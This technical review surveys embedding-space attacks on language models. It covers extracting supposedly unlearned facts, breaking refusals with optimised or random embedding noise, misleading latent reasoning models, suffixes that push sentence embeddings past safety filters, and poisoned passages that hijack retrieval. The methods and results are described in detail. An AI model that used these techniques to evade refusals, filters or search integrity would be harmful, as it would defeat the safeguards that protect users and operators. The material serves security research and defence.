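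The best attack recovered the answers to 17 questions (30.9%). In this attack, the researchers applied the model's output head to the hidden states of every layer at each step of the reply, in case a layer held an answer that later layers suppressed. The table gives the cumulative success rates in percent.

| Attack | Layers read | 1 added vector | 5 added vectors | 20 added vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
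| Individual | Last only | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Individual | All | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Universal | Last only | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Universal | All | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The first 16 of the 32 layers contributed nothing. Some of the attack's advantage comes from reading more layers, which gives it more chances to be right.

The original model scored 34.5% with one try at each question, while the attack scored 30.9% with up to 100, so these figures don't show that the attack restored nine tenths of the lost knowledge. When Schwinn and colleagues gave the unlearned model 100 tries without an attack, sampling its replies at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more common), it got 27.8%. The attack's advantage was clearer per attempt, with 9.7% of attempts that triggered the affirmative opening giving the right answer, compared with 3.6% for sampling. The unlearned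 model therefore still held many of the facts, and repeated sampling could also extract them, though less efficiently than the embedding attack.

The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on these facts, then made it unlearn some of them with two standard methods. They scored replies by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Ordinary prompting gave 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other, and embedding attacks raised both scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. Some of this rise may come from the model starting to answer in full sentences, which share more common words with the reference even when the fact is wrong. Running the same attack on a model that was never trained on these facts would have shown how much.

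### Why more vectors sometimes did worse

In every row of the table, attacks with twenty added vectors did worse on the Harry Potter questions than attacks with one, even though twenty vectors can do everything that one can. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

The loss covers only the opening of the reply, while the attacker wants what comes after it. For Llama 2 7B, one added vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers and 20 have 81,920. This freedom lets the optimiser find vectors that force the opening very strongly but make the model write nonsense afterwards. Vectors that had moved further from their starting point were associated with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers, which fits this explanation. Averaging the loss over many questions, as universal attacks do, limits the freedom because vectors that exploit a quirk of one question tend to fail on the others. Universal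 attacks did better than individual ones.

In the refusal experiments, individual attacks on Llama 2 improved with more vectors, but the final vectors of a universal attack on Vicuna worked on 87.1% of requests with five vectors and 71.2% with 20. Vectors from the last step of a universal attack were generally less successful than those from earlier steps, which is one reason cumulative scores are so much higher than final ones. On TOFU, the number of vectors made hardly any difference.

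### Finding an answer or supplying it

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that an attack making a model produce a fact does not necessarily mean the model had learned it. They used the complete answer as the target and counted how many added vectors the attack needed to produce it. If the attack detected knowledge, it should have needed the most vectors for a model that had not been trained on the invented authors.

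On TOFU, the attack needed about as many vectors to elicit answers from Llama 2 after unlearning as before. The untouched base model needed 3.07 vectors on average, and the model trained on the facts needed 2.95. After unlearning with seven different methods, the averages were between 3.06 and 3.40, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A further test dropped the questions and used random characters as the target. One vector could make a model write 150 of them, and ten vectors could make it write more than 400.

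This is possible because the vector can carry the text, with the model doing little more than decoding it. A random string of 150 characters, drawn from the 94 symbols used, contains about 980 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits.

This objection doesn't directly apply to the Harry Potter result, because Schwinn and colleagues kept the answers out of the target and the optimiser had no way to encode "Ron Weasley" in the vectors. But it means that a test of unlearning is informative only if the target doesn't contain the answer, and the test is much more convincing with a control model that never learned the facts.

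Another safeguard is to test the vectors on unseen text, which they cannot contain. In a separate experiment, Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then asked Llama 3 8B to continue 100 other sentences. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, rose from 0.11 to 0.22. However, the vectors could have picked up the book's style and the names of its characters, which alone would raise the overlap.

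### Random noise instead of gradients

All of these attacks compute gradients. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, asked what happens without them. In October 2026 they reported an attack that adds independent Gaussian noise to every embedding of a harmful prompt, lets the model reply, and tries again with fresh noise if the reply is safe:

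$$e'_i = e_i + z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Random noise added to the input embeddings will probably work badly as an attack. In D dimensions, a random vector of length ρ has a component of only about ρ/√D along any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of its length, so the noise would have to be about 64 times as long as a gradient step to change the loss by a similar amount, at least where the loss is roughly linear. Random noise also did far less damage than adversarial changes in the early work on images.

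Dubey and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate (off-topic or garbled), and the researchers read every reply it marked unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts broken, meaning that at least one reply was unsafe. The gradient attack is the one by Schwinn and colleagues. The last column gives the average number of noisy attempts before the first unsafe reply.

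| Model | No attack | Gradient attack | Random noise | Attempts with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 | 1.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 100 | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 100 | 1.6 |

The first column gives the results without noise and is the baseline for the others. Two of the models were already unsafe without any attack, so the noise could make them only slightly worse. Llama 3.1 is the best test of the noise's effect. Without noise, the same 20 tries per prompt broke only 8 of the 100 prompts, so the noise must have caused most of the model's failures under attack. A successful attack usually took one or two attempts.

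Random noise did not clearly beat a well-run gradient attack, however. On Mistral the gradient attack broke 70% of prompts and doing nothing broke 99%, so the added vectors evidently made the model less likely to give a harmful answer. That looks like overfitting, or an attack that needed more tuning. The two methods also had different budgets. The gradient attack got 20 runs per prompt, while noise got as many as it needed, which for one prompt on Qwen was 160. Within 20 runs, noise broke 93% of Qwen's prompts, slightly fewer than the gradient attack did. (Dubey and colleagues say that more runs didn't help the other methods, whose replies hardly varied.)

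The standard for "unsafe" was also broad, and included partial answers and loops of harmful text. The paper lists eight cases that only noise could break. Seven are requests for a personal treatment plan for an illness or for a bot that recommends investments. These are much milder than most requests people associate with jailbreaks, although the paper also mentions more serious ones.

The noise was often large. Dubey and colleagues chose its size for each model after trying several sizes on a few prompts, and they estimate that it ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's embedding. If the noise is too weak, the model still refuses, and if it is too strong, the reply turns to gibberish. In between, many random directions seem to disturb the refusal while leaving enough of the request for the model to answer it. An attacker targeting a small open-weight model therefore does not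 need gradients, only the ability to add noise to the input vectors. This might also be possible on a server that accepts embeddings from its clients, but Dubey and colleagues ran all their models themselves and did not try it.

### Models that reason in vectors

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. Latent reasoning models replace these steps with a short series of vectors, often around ten, and write only the answer in words. Each vector depends on the question x and on the vectors before it:

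$$h_i = f_\theta(x,\,h_1,\dots,h_{i-1})$$

Latent reasoning is faster than writing out the steps, but the model works with continuous vectors that match no token, and a small change in one could carry over into the next. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on eight models and six benchmarks. The attacks changed the models' inputs rather than changing the vectors directly. For the five text models, they used gradients to choose a prefix of three or five ordinary tokens that made a particular wrong answer more likely than the right one. For the three models that take images, they changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice.

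On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a five-token prefix cut the accuracy of CODI, a latent reasoning model, from 56.00% to 3.89%. Llama 3.2 1B, which CODI was built from, writes its reasoning steps as text, and its accuracy fell from 40.67% to 25.33%. The other four latent text models ended with accuracies between 0.2% and 4.2%, while a second model that reasons in text fell from 77.33% to 61.44%.

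Numbers in the prefix caused much of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers allowed only non-numerical tokens in a three-token prefix, CODI's accuracy was 26%, compared with 7.78% without this restriction. CODI and the other latent models had also received extra training that the two text reasoners had not, so the vectors may not be the only reason for the gap between the two groups.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether the attack worked through the latent vectors by swapping those vectors between clean and attacked questions. The accuracy of a model called CoLaR fell from 27.33% to 1.00% when clean questions were paired with vectors from attacked ones, and recovered from 0% to 25.33% when attacked questions were paired with clean vectors. Nearly all the damage in CoLaR therefore passes through the vectors. The same swaps made almost no difference in RoT, another text model.

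The image models hardly used their latent vectors. On a visual search benchmark, a model called LVR scored 72.00% on clean images, and it scored the same when the researchers replaced all its latent vectors with zeros. The attack reduced its score to 0.33%. The researchers suspect that the model settles on an answer before the latent reasoning starts, and that the attack changes this early preference. The comparison model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which reasons in text, wrote a longer chain and had more chances to correct itself, but its score still fell from 42.00% to 8.67%.

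## The gap between embedding vectors and real text

The vectors that an embedding attack finds usually match no token, so nobody can type them into a chat window. To use them on a hosted model, an attacker would first have to turn them into text. The obvious way is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, but this usually destroys most of the attack's effect. An attack can also change a model's behaviour by moving its input vectors so little that the nearest tokens stay the same.

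### The cell around each token

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 token embeddings. If the embedding space has 4,096 dimensions, almost every vector in it matches none of them. But every vector has a nearest token, and the vectors nearest to one token form a cell around it. Rounding a vector means replacing it with its nearest token.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proves that infinitely many vectors round to each token. Suppose a token's nearest neighbour is at distance d. Every other token is then at least d away, so any vector less than d/2 from the token is more than d/2 from all the others and rounds to that token. An attacker can therefore move anywhere within this ball of radius d/2 without changing the rounded text.

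The shape of a cell depends on how we measure nearness. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, its boundaries are flat and lie halfway between token embeddings. With cosine similarity, length doesn't matter, so making a vector ten times as long leaves it in the same cell. Some researchers, including Khashabi and colleagues in their experiments, choose the token with the largest dot product, which favours long embeddings. If token a is (1, 0) and token b is (2, 1), the embedding of a has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with b, so it rounds to b. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the dot product is not a distance.

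### Twenty small moves

Suppose that all token embeddings are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Any two are then √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the nearest wall of each cell is 0.71 away. Suppose also that a model refuses a 20-token prompt when a linear score is high:

$$R(E)=\sum_{i=1}^{20} w\cdot e_i,\qquad \|w\|_2=1$$

An attacker moves each embedding by 0.05 in the direction −w. Each move lowers the score by 0.05, so the total falls by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. Each vector has covered only a fourteenth of the distance to the nearest wall, so all 20 still round to their original tokens. Rounding them would restore the original score and undo the attack. (A server could use this as a defence, by rounding every vector it receives.)

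The small moves add up because they all change the score in the same direction. In 4,096 dimensions, random moves of the same length would typically change it by only about 0.0035.

An attacker who can only swap tokens may do worse here than one who can change the embeddings. Suppose there are 4,096 tokens and w depends equally on all of them, so each token contributes either +1/64 or −1/64 to the score. One swap can then lower the score by at most 1/32, and replacing the entire prompt can lower it by at most 0.63. If w instead pointed along one token's embedding, removing one occurrence of that token would lower the score by about 1.

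The nearest wall of a cell is 0.71 away, in the direction of another token. A random vector has a very small component in any such direction, so in this example it would typically have to be more than ten times as long as the embeddings before the result rounded to a different token. If real embeddings are at all similar, even fairly strong random noise, such as Dubey and colleagues used to break refusals, may leave the rounded text unchanged.

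In a real model, the token embeddings can't all be orthogonal, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 vectors at right angles to each other and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Some tokens also have much closer neighbours than others. The refusal depends on many layers of nonlinear computation, so the effects of small moves may not add up. Experiments are needed to show whether moves within the cells can control a real model.

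### Prompts that round to unrelated text

Khashabi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting news by topic. At the same time, they penalised the distance between the soft prompt p and the embeddings of an unrelated text q:

$$\ell'(p)=\ell_{\text{task}}(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\|p-E(q)\|_2^2}{L}$$

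Here L is the number of tokens in q, and γ sets the penalty's weight. The 62 texts used for q were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text.

The soft prompts did their tasks nearly as well as prompts trained without the penalty. On the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the rounded prompts overlapped with the chosen texts by 98.1%. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was at most 2%. One prompt rounded exactly to a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range, yet it sorted reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 50.3% for prompts trained without the penalty.

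Soft prompts that rounded to a correct description of their task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text. The relative loss averaged 1.6% for correct descriptions and 1.5% for irrelevant texts. The loss shrank as models grew, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, although even the largest is tiny by current standards. Very short prompts were harder to round to a chosen text, and with only four tokens, the overlap with that text was below 60%.

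The tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors reveal little about what the prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers harmless text, made by replacing each vector with its nearest token, but the vectors make the model discriminate against a minority.

### Small moves toward safe answers

A defender can use the same freedom. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the embeddings of each prompt so that the model's reply becomes less harmful. They don't retrain the model or compute gradients through it. Instead they use OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and try to lower the highest score. The method works as follows:

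1. The model answers the prompt and the API scores the answer. If the score is below 0.1, the method stops.
2. Otherwise, the method makes eight copies of the prompt's embeddings X, adds different Gaussian noise Uᵢ to each, and scores the answers that they produce.
3. From the changes in the score Φ, it estimates a gradient:

$$g=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

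4. It moves X by a fixed distance in the direction −g and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

The noise scale μ and the distance vary by model. The method also pulls the embeddings back if their cosine similarity to the original prompt falls below 0.2. This limit is loose because it allows angles of up to 78 degrees.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests, such as role-play scenarios, from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 400 direct requests from HarmBench. Each model gave three answers to each request, of up to 128 tokens each. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the API flagged as harmful, before and after the method was applied. The last column shows the average number of rounds for the disguised requests that needed at least one.

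| Model | Disguised requests (2,000) | Direct requests (400) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 |

In every case, the final embeddings rounded to the original tokens, so any method that uses only tokens would have detected no difference. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the unchanged tokens to small steps and large cells, though they don't report how large the cells are. On Llama, one step is 1.3 long over the whole prompt, or about 0.11 per token if it is spread evenly across a disguised request of average length.

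The direction of the steps probably matters too. A prompt of 142 tokens has about 580,000 adjustable numbers on Llama, and the method tries only eight random directions among them, so its estimated gradient is close to random. As in the orthogonal example, a step in a nearly random direction is unlikely to lead into another token's cell. It is therefore more surprising that these steps changed the answers than that they never changed the tokens.

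It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from following a gradient. On Llama, the number of noisy copies made little difference, even when the researchers used only one. With one copy, the estimate is the random direction or its opposite, whichever seems to lower the score. Many random directions may therefore lead Llama to a safe answer, and the method keeps trying until an answer passes the API's check. A fair control would take random steps with the same stopping rule. The closest comparison is RESTA, a defence that adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over the results. It reduced Llama's flagged answers only from 218 to 199, but it doesn't use the API.

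The API also supplies both the target and the final grade, so the zeros in the table partly reflect the stopping rule. An operator with access to the API could get the same zeros by withholding every flagged answer. Changing the embeddings would be better if it produced useful answers instead, but the scores measure only harm, and gibberish would presumably score well. The method didn't raise the harm scores on 210 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, but it left most of those answers unchanged because they were already safe enough.

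Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to reverse the method to make answers more harmful, but this failed. They take the failure as indirect evidence that safety training makes the region around a refusal hard to attack with little effort. Dubey and colleagues later broke the same Llama model with random noise on every prompt they tried. The two studies used different noise, prompts and judges, but the failed reversal now looks more like a weakness of the search. Saglam and Kalogerias note that when nearly every answer scores close to zero, the differences between scores are mostly random and can't guide the method.

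### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Attackers who need real text can keep the search closer to it from the start. In a relaxation method, each position in the prompt holds a mixture of tokens instead of a single one. The mixture has a weight πᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

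$$e(\pi)=\sum_{v=1}^{V}\pi_v E_v$$

A mixture with all its weight on "hate" is the embedding of "hate". One with 0.7 on "hate" and 0.3 on "like" lies on the line between the two embeddings, so a gradient can shift the mixture gradually from one word to the other. A mixture is also more restricted than a free vector, because an average can't be longer than the longest embedding in it.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) applies this technique to jailbreaks. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses it to work out which prompt produced a given output, starting from mixtures that weight every token equally. Both methods must end by choosing one token for each position, usually the one with the largest weight.

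This last step can undo much of the search. Suppose three tokens have embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.2, 0.2), and the loss is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5). A mixture of 0.51 a and 0.49 b has a loss of almost zero. Rounding to the token with the largest weight gives a, with a loss of 0.5. Rounding to the nearest token gives c, with a loss of 0.18, although c had no weight in the mixture. In a longer prompt, the optimiser adjusts all the positions to work together, but rounding changes each one separately.

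One remedy is to push the mixtures gradually toward single tokens during the search, so that little rounding is needed at the end. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, argue that this can overcome what they call the projection gap, but they don't compare results before and after rounding. Another remedy is to test real text before choosing it. The method in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) repeatedly samples tokens according to their weights until it finds a sentence that the target model translates badly.

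### Success before and after rounding

The clearest measurement comes from a harmless task, making models answer in German. Researchers can do this by adding a steering vector, a direction that brings about some behaviour, to a model's hidden states. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for 20 input vectors that would produce nearly the same hidden states as steering does, without changing anything inside the model.

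The free vectors worked on 29 of 30 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 28 of 30 for Qwen3 1.7B. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest token by cosine similarity, the resulting text never produced an answer in German. A search with the same target that tested real tokens at every step worked on 16 of the 30 prompts for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

Suitable text exists, since people can simply ask for an answer in German, so the zero means that rounding produced the wrong text. The loss from using real tokens also depends on the settings. When Akar doubled the strength of the steering vector, the token search succeeded on 26 prompts for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. The free vectors succeeded on 28 for Gemma but only 21 for Qwen, because Qwen often returned nothing. With 30 prompts and mostly a single run per setting, differences of a few prompts mean little, but the fall from 29 to zero after rounding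 is too large to be chance.

The loss is also large for jailbreaks, though harder to measure. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) ran the attack by Schwinn and colleagues on five models and rounded its vectors to the nearest tokens. They compared it with four other methods on 200 harmful requests per model. Their own method keeps the vectors close to the average token embedding during the search and then rounds them. They also tested the mixture method from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, which they had to program themselves. The other two were GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them, so it needs no rounding, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. AutoDAN's success rates ranged from 18% to 55%. The table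 gives the rates for the other methods in percent.

| Model | Free vectors, rounded | Mixtures, rounded | Vectors near the average, rounded | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 7.0 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.0 | 18.5 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 13.0 | 19.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| MPT 7B | 17.0 | 22.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 45.0 |

Schwinn and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% for their vectors before rounding, but these aren't directly comparable with Chacko and colleagues' results. Schwinn and colleagues reported cumulative rates and used different prompts and a different judge. Chacko and colleagues judged one answer per request, and counted it as a success only if it received both a yes from a language model and a high score from a second model trained to rate harm. The comparison also lacks a baseline of requests without an attack.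 Mistral 7B often complies with harmful requests anyway, so some of the successes may not be due to the added text.

Staying near the average should help because token embeddings cluster there. A vector far outside the cluster has no token close to it, so rounding moves it a long way. But most of the improvement on Llama 2 must come from other differences in the optimisation, because Chacko and colleagues' method still scored 26.5% without the pull toward the centre, compared with 5% for Schwinn and colleagues' rounded vectors. The pull mattered much more on Vicuna, where removing it cut the score from 48% to 17.5%.

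Rounding the vectors to real tokens can also improve the answers. Chacko and colleagues show three cases in which the unrounded vectors made the model begin as intended but then produce garbled or endlessly repeated fragments, while the rounded tokens produced a coherent answer. Presumably the vectors had overfitted to the opening of the answer, and rounding them gave the model the kind of input it had seen in training.

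## Attacks on sentence embeddings used by filters and search

Rounding spoils most freely optimised vectors, but an attacker may not need them to fool a safety filter or a search system. Many of these systems represent each text only by a single sentence embedding, so the attacker only has to write real text whose embedding falls in the wrong region of the embedding space.

### One vector per text

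A lightweight safety filter has two parts. A ready-made encoder turns a prompt or an answer into a sentence embedding e, and a small classifier, trained on harmful and harmless examples, turns e into a probability. The simplest such classifier is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid e)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(w\cdot e+b)\big)}$$

Training sets the vector w and the number b. A filter that blocks every text with a probability above 0.5 blocks those for which w·e + b is positive, so its boundary is flat. Running this classifier takes much less compute than running a second language model on each text, but the classifier can't recover information the encoder has lost.

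A dense retrieval system embeds all its passages in advance. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity or dot product with the query's, without checking whether those passages answer it.

Search is harder to attack than a filter. A harmful prompt only has to cross the filter's boundary, but a planted passage has to outrank nearly all the genuine passages, and there may be millions of them.

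### A direction that all embeddings share

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that sentence embeddings lie in a narrow band around their mean direction. They averaged the embeddings of about 1,000 Wikipedia entries and measured how close ordinary texts are to that mean. On the encoder sentence-t5-base, the similarity was 0.71 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. On four other models it ranged from 0.36 to 0.81. If embeddings pointed in all directions equally, their mean would be close to zero and two unrelated texts would have a similarity of about 0.

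Take four texts with the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Each has length 1, and their mean is (0.8, 0, 0). The first text has an average similarity of 0.64 to the four, counting itself. If a suffix moves it to (0.96, 0.28, 0), the average rises to 0.77. The attacker doesn't need to know the other texts, only the mean direction, and a suffix that adds this direction should work on any text. (Liang and colleagues use similarity to other texts and similarity to the mean direction interchangeably. The two differ by a constant factor, the length of the mean, so they rank suffixes in the same order.)

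Suppose the first text is harmful and the other three are harmless. A filter could use the second coordinate, with a boundary at 0.3. Logistic regression with w = (0, 20, 0) and b = −6 gives the first text a probability of 0.998 of being harmful. With the suffix, the probability drops to 0.40 and the text gets through. Because the embedding always has length 1, a larger component along the mean makes the coordinates that distinguish texts smaller overall.

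### Finding the suffix

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of finding a suffix for sentence-t5-base, which has a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens:

1. Brute force appends every token to a set of texts, repeated up to 16 times, and measures how close the results are to the mean. This took 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.
2. A faster method embeds each token on its own, repeated a few times, and tests only the tokens closest to the mean on real texts. This took 13 seconds and needs only the encoder's output.
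3. A gradient method treats the suffix as free vectors, computes the direction that would move the texts toward the mean fastest, and then tests the tokens nearest to it. This took 72 seconds and needs the encoder's parameters, but it can also find suffixes made of several different tokens.

Both fast methods found the same best single tokens as brute-force search. The best token raised the average similarity from 0.71 to 0.79, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The effect was weaker on some other encoders, such as e5-base-v2, where similarity rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

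The gradient method has to turn vectors into tokens, but it tests many candidates on real texts instead of just taking the nearest one. Liang and colleagues were surprised to find suitable tokens so close to the ideal vector. They suggest that rare tokens keep nearly random embeddings because training hardly updates them, and that a few of these happen to lie near the ideal vector.

They also looked for suffixes that move a text's embedding away from that of its paraphrase. On sentence-t5-base, the best suffix lowered the similarity between the two from 0.96 to 0.89. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model they used as an encoder, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.34.

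### How much the filters lose

Liang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to detect harmful prompts and answers. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the results for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a much larger encoder, when the attack uses a suffix found by the gradient method.

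| Classifier | Prompts, clean | Prompts, with suffix | Answers, clean | Answers, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

An AUC of 0.2 is much worse than guessing, and means that the filters usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A suffix found on sentence-t5-base did almost as much damage to these filters, so an attacker may not need access to the filter's encoder. Filters built on another large encoder, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, held up better. Their AUC started at 0.95 to 0.97, and none of the suffixes listed for that encoder lowered it below 0.67.

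The classifiers learned from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful prompts, and a filter with more training data might be less fragile. Liang and colleagues blame the failures on a lack of training examples outside the band. If that were the whole explanation, pushing texts away from the mean should also fool the filters, but when the researchers tried this, the AUC went up. The four-text example suggests why. A text that moves away from the mean has larger values in its other coordinates, so the filter has more to go on. (The suffixes that pushed away from the mean also moved the texts only about half as far.)

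To get past a filter on answers, the attacker asks the chat model to end its reply with the suffix. Liang and colleagues show screenshots of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and SparkDesk refusing a request and then answering it after such a change. This is weak evidence about filters, because outsiders don't know which filters these services use, and because asking a model to repeat an odd word 16 times could weaken its refusal directly.

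An embedding close to harmless text doesn't always fool a classifier. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) disguised prompts with look-alike letters, invisible characters and emoji. The closest disguised prompt was 1.02 from a clean one, less than the average distance of 1.71 between two clean prompts. Their detectors still classified about 99% of prompts correctly. They take the small distance as a sign of hidden fragility, but they don't demonstrate an attack that exploits it.

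### Subtracting the mean

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose to estimate the mean embedding ē from a large amount of text, subtract it from every embedding and rescale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde e=\frac{e-\bar e}{\|e-\bar e\|_2}$$

In the example, the four embeddings become (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The first text's average similarity to them is now 0, with or without the suffix. This alone doesn't prove much, because the four vectors sum to zero and any text would have an average similarity of 0.

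For the filter, the second coordinate matters more. With the suffix, the first text becomes (0.16, 0.28, 0) after subtraction and about (0.50, 0.87, 0) after rescaling. A filter trained on the corrected embeddings would put its boundary near 0.5 on the second coordinate and block the text. But a stronger suffix that moved the original embedding to (0.995, 0.1, 0) would give about (0.89, 0.46, 0), which falls below the boundary and gets through.

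On sentence-t5-base, the correction removed most or all of the damage from the suffixes and raised the AUC on clean text. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gave little protection. Liang and colleagues explain that normal texts vary very little along the mean direction, so dividing by this small variation magnifies the suffix's effect.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared subtraction with a variant that removes the whole component along the mean direction:

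$$r=e-(u\cdot e)\,u,\qquad e'=\frac{r}{\|r\|_2}$$

Here u is the mean embedding ē rescaled to length 1, and r is what remains of e after removing its component along u. In the example, this variant turns the first text into (0, 1, 0) both with and without the suffix, so it undoes the shift completely. Ren and colleagues measured usefulness rather than resistance to attacks. Across 38 encoders, the variant clearly improved classification on 29 and clearly harmed it on none, but they had favoured encoders with a large mean in choosing what to test. The gains were mostly below one percentage point. They also tried whitening, a more drastic correction that evens out the variation in all directions, on five encoders, and it made all five worse.

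The correction therefore has few drawbacks, but there is little evidence that it stops attacks. Liang and colleagues tested it only on suffixes found without it. An adaptive attacker would apply the correction during the search and look for tokens that still lower the filter's score. The correction doesn't prevent this, because it removes only one direction and an encoder has hundreds of others. Liang and colleagues also suggest removing rare and malformed tokens from the vocabulary or resetting their embeddings, which would leave an attacker with fewer unusual tokens to try.

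### Passages that match many queries

Researchers call it corpus poisoning when an attacker plants passages in the collection that a search system indexes, for example by posting them on a wiki. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that rank highly for many queries, including queries the attacker has never seen. For queries with embeddings q₁, …, q_N and a passage with embedding p, the average dot product is

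$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\cdot p=\bar q\cdot p$$

where q̄ is the mean of the query embeddings. The attacker therefore has only one target, whatever the number of queries. If p must have length 1, the best choice is q̄ divided by its own length, and the average similarity is then exactly the length of q̄. For the four texts above, that is 0.8. Queries on a single topic have similar embeddings and so a longer mean, which makes them easier to target than queries about everything.

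Systems that rank by dot product have a further weakness, because a passage whose embedding has a very large magnitude can score highly on many queries at once. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on Contriever, which uses dot product, a single 50-token passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen queries on Natural Questions, a collection of 2.6 million passages. Attacking other encoders took more passages. The attacker can split the queries into groups and write one passage for each. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack reached at least half of the queries on every encoder in the main comparison.

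Zhong and colleagues chose tokens with HotFlip's gradient estimates, which produced gibberish passages. The passages worked well on other collections but almost never on other encoders, and they had no effect on BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

### A message with a trigger

Gibberish in the search results is a nuisance, but most attackers want people to read something. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, start each passage with a fixed message and optimise only a trigger of 100 tokens after it:

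1. They average the embeddings of sample queries to get the target, and start with an arbitrary trigger.
2. At 20 random positions, they use gradients to shortlist 128 replacement tokens each. To make the estimates more reliable, they average the gradients over 50 slightly altered triggers.
3. They test the shortlisted tokens one position at a time and keep the best.
4. They repeat this 100 times.

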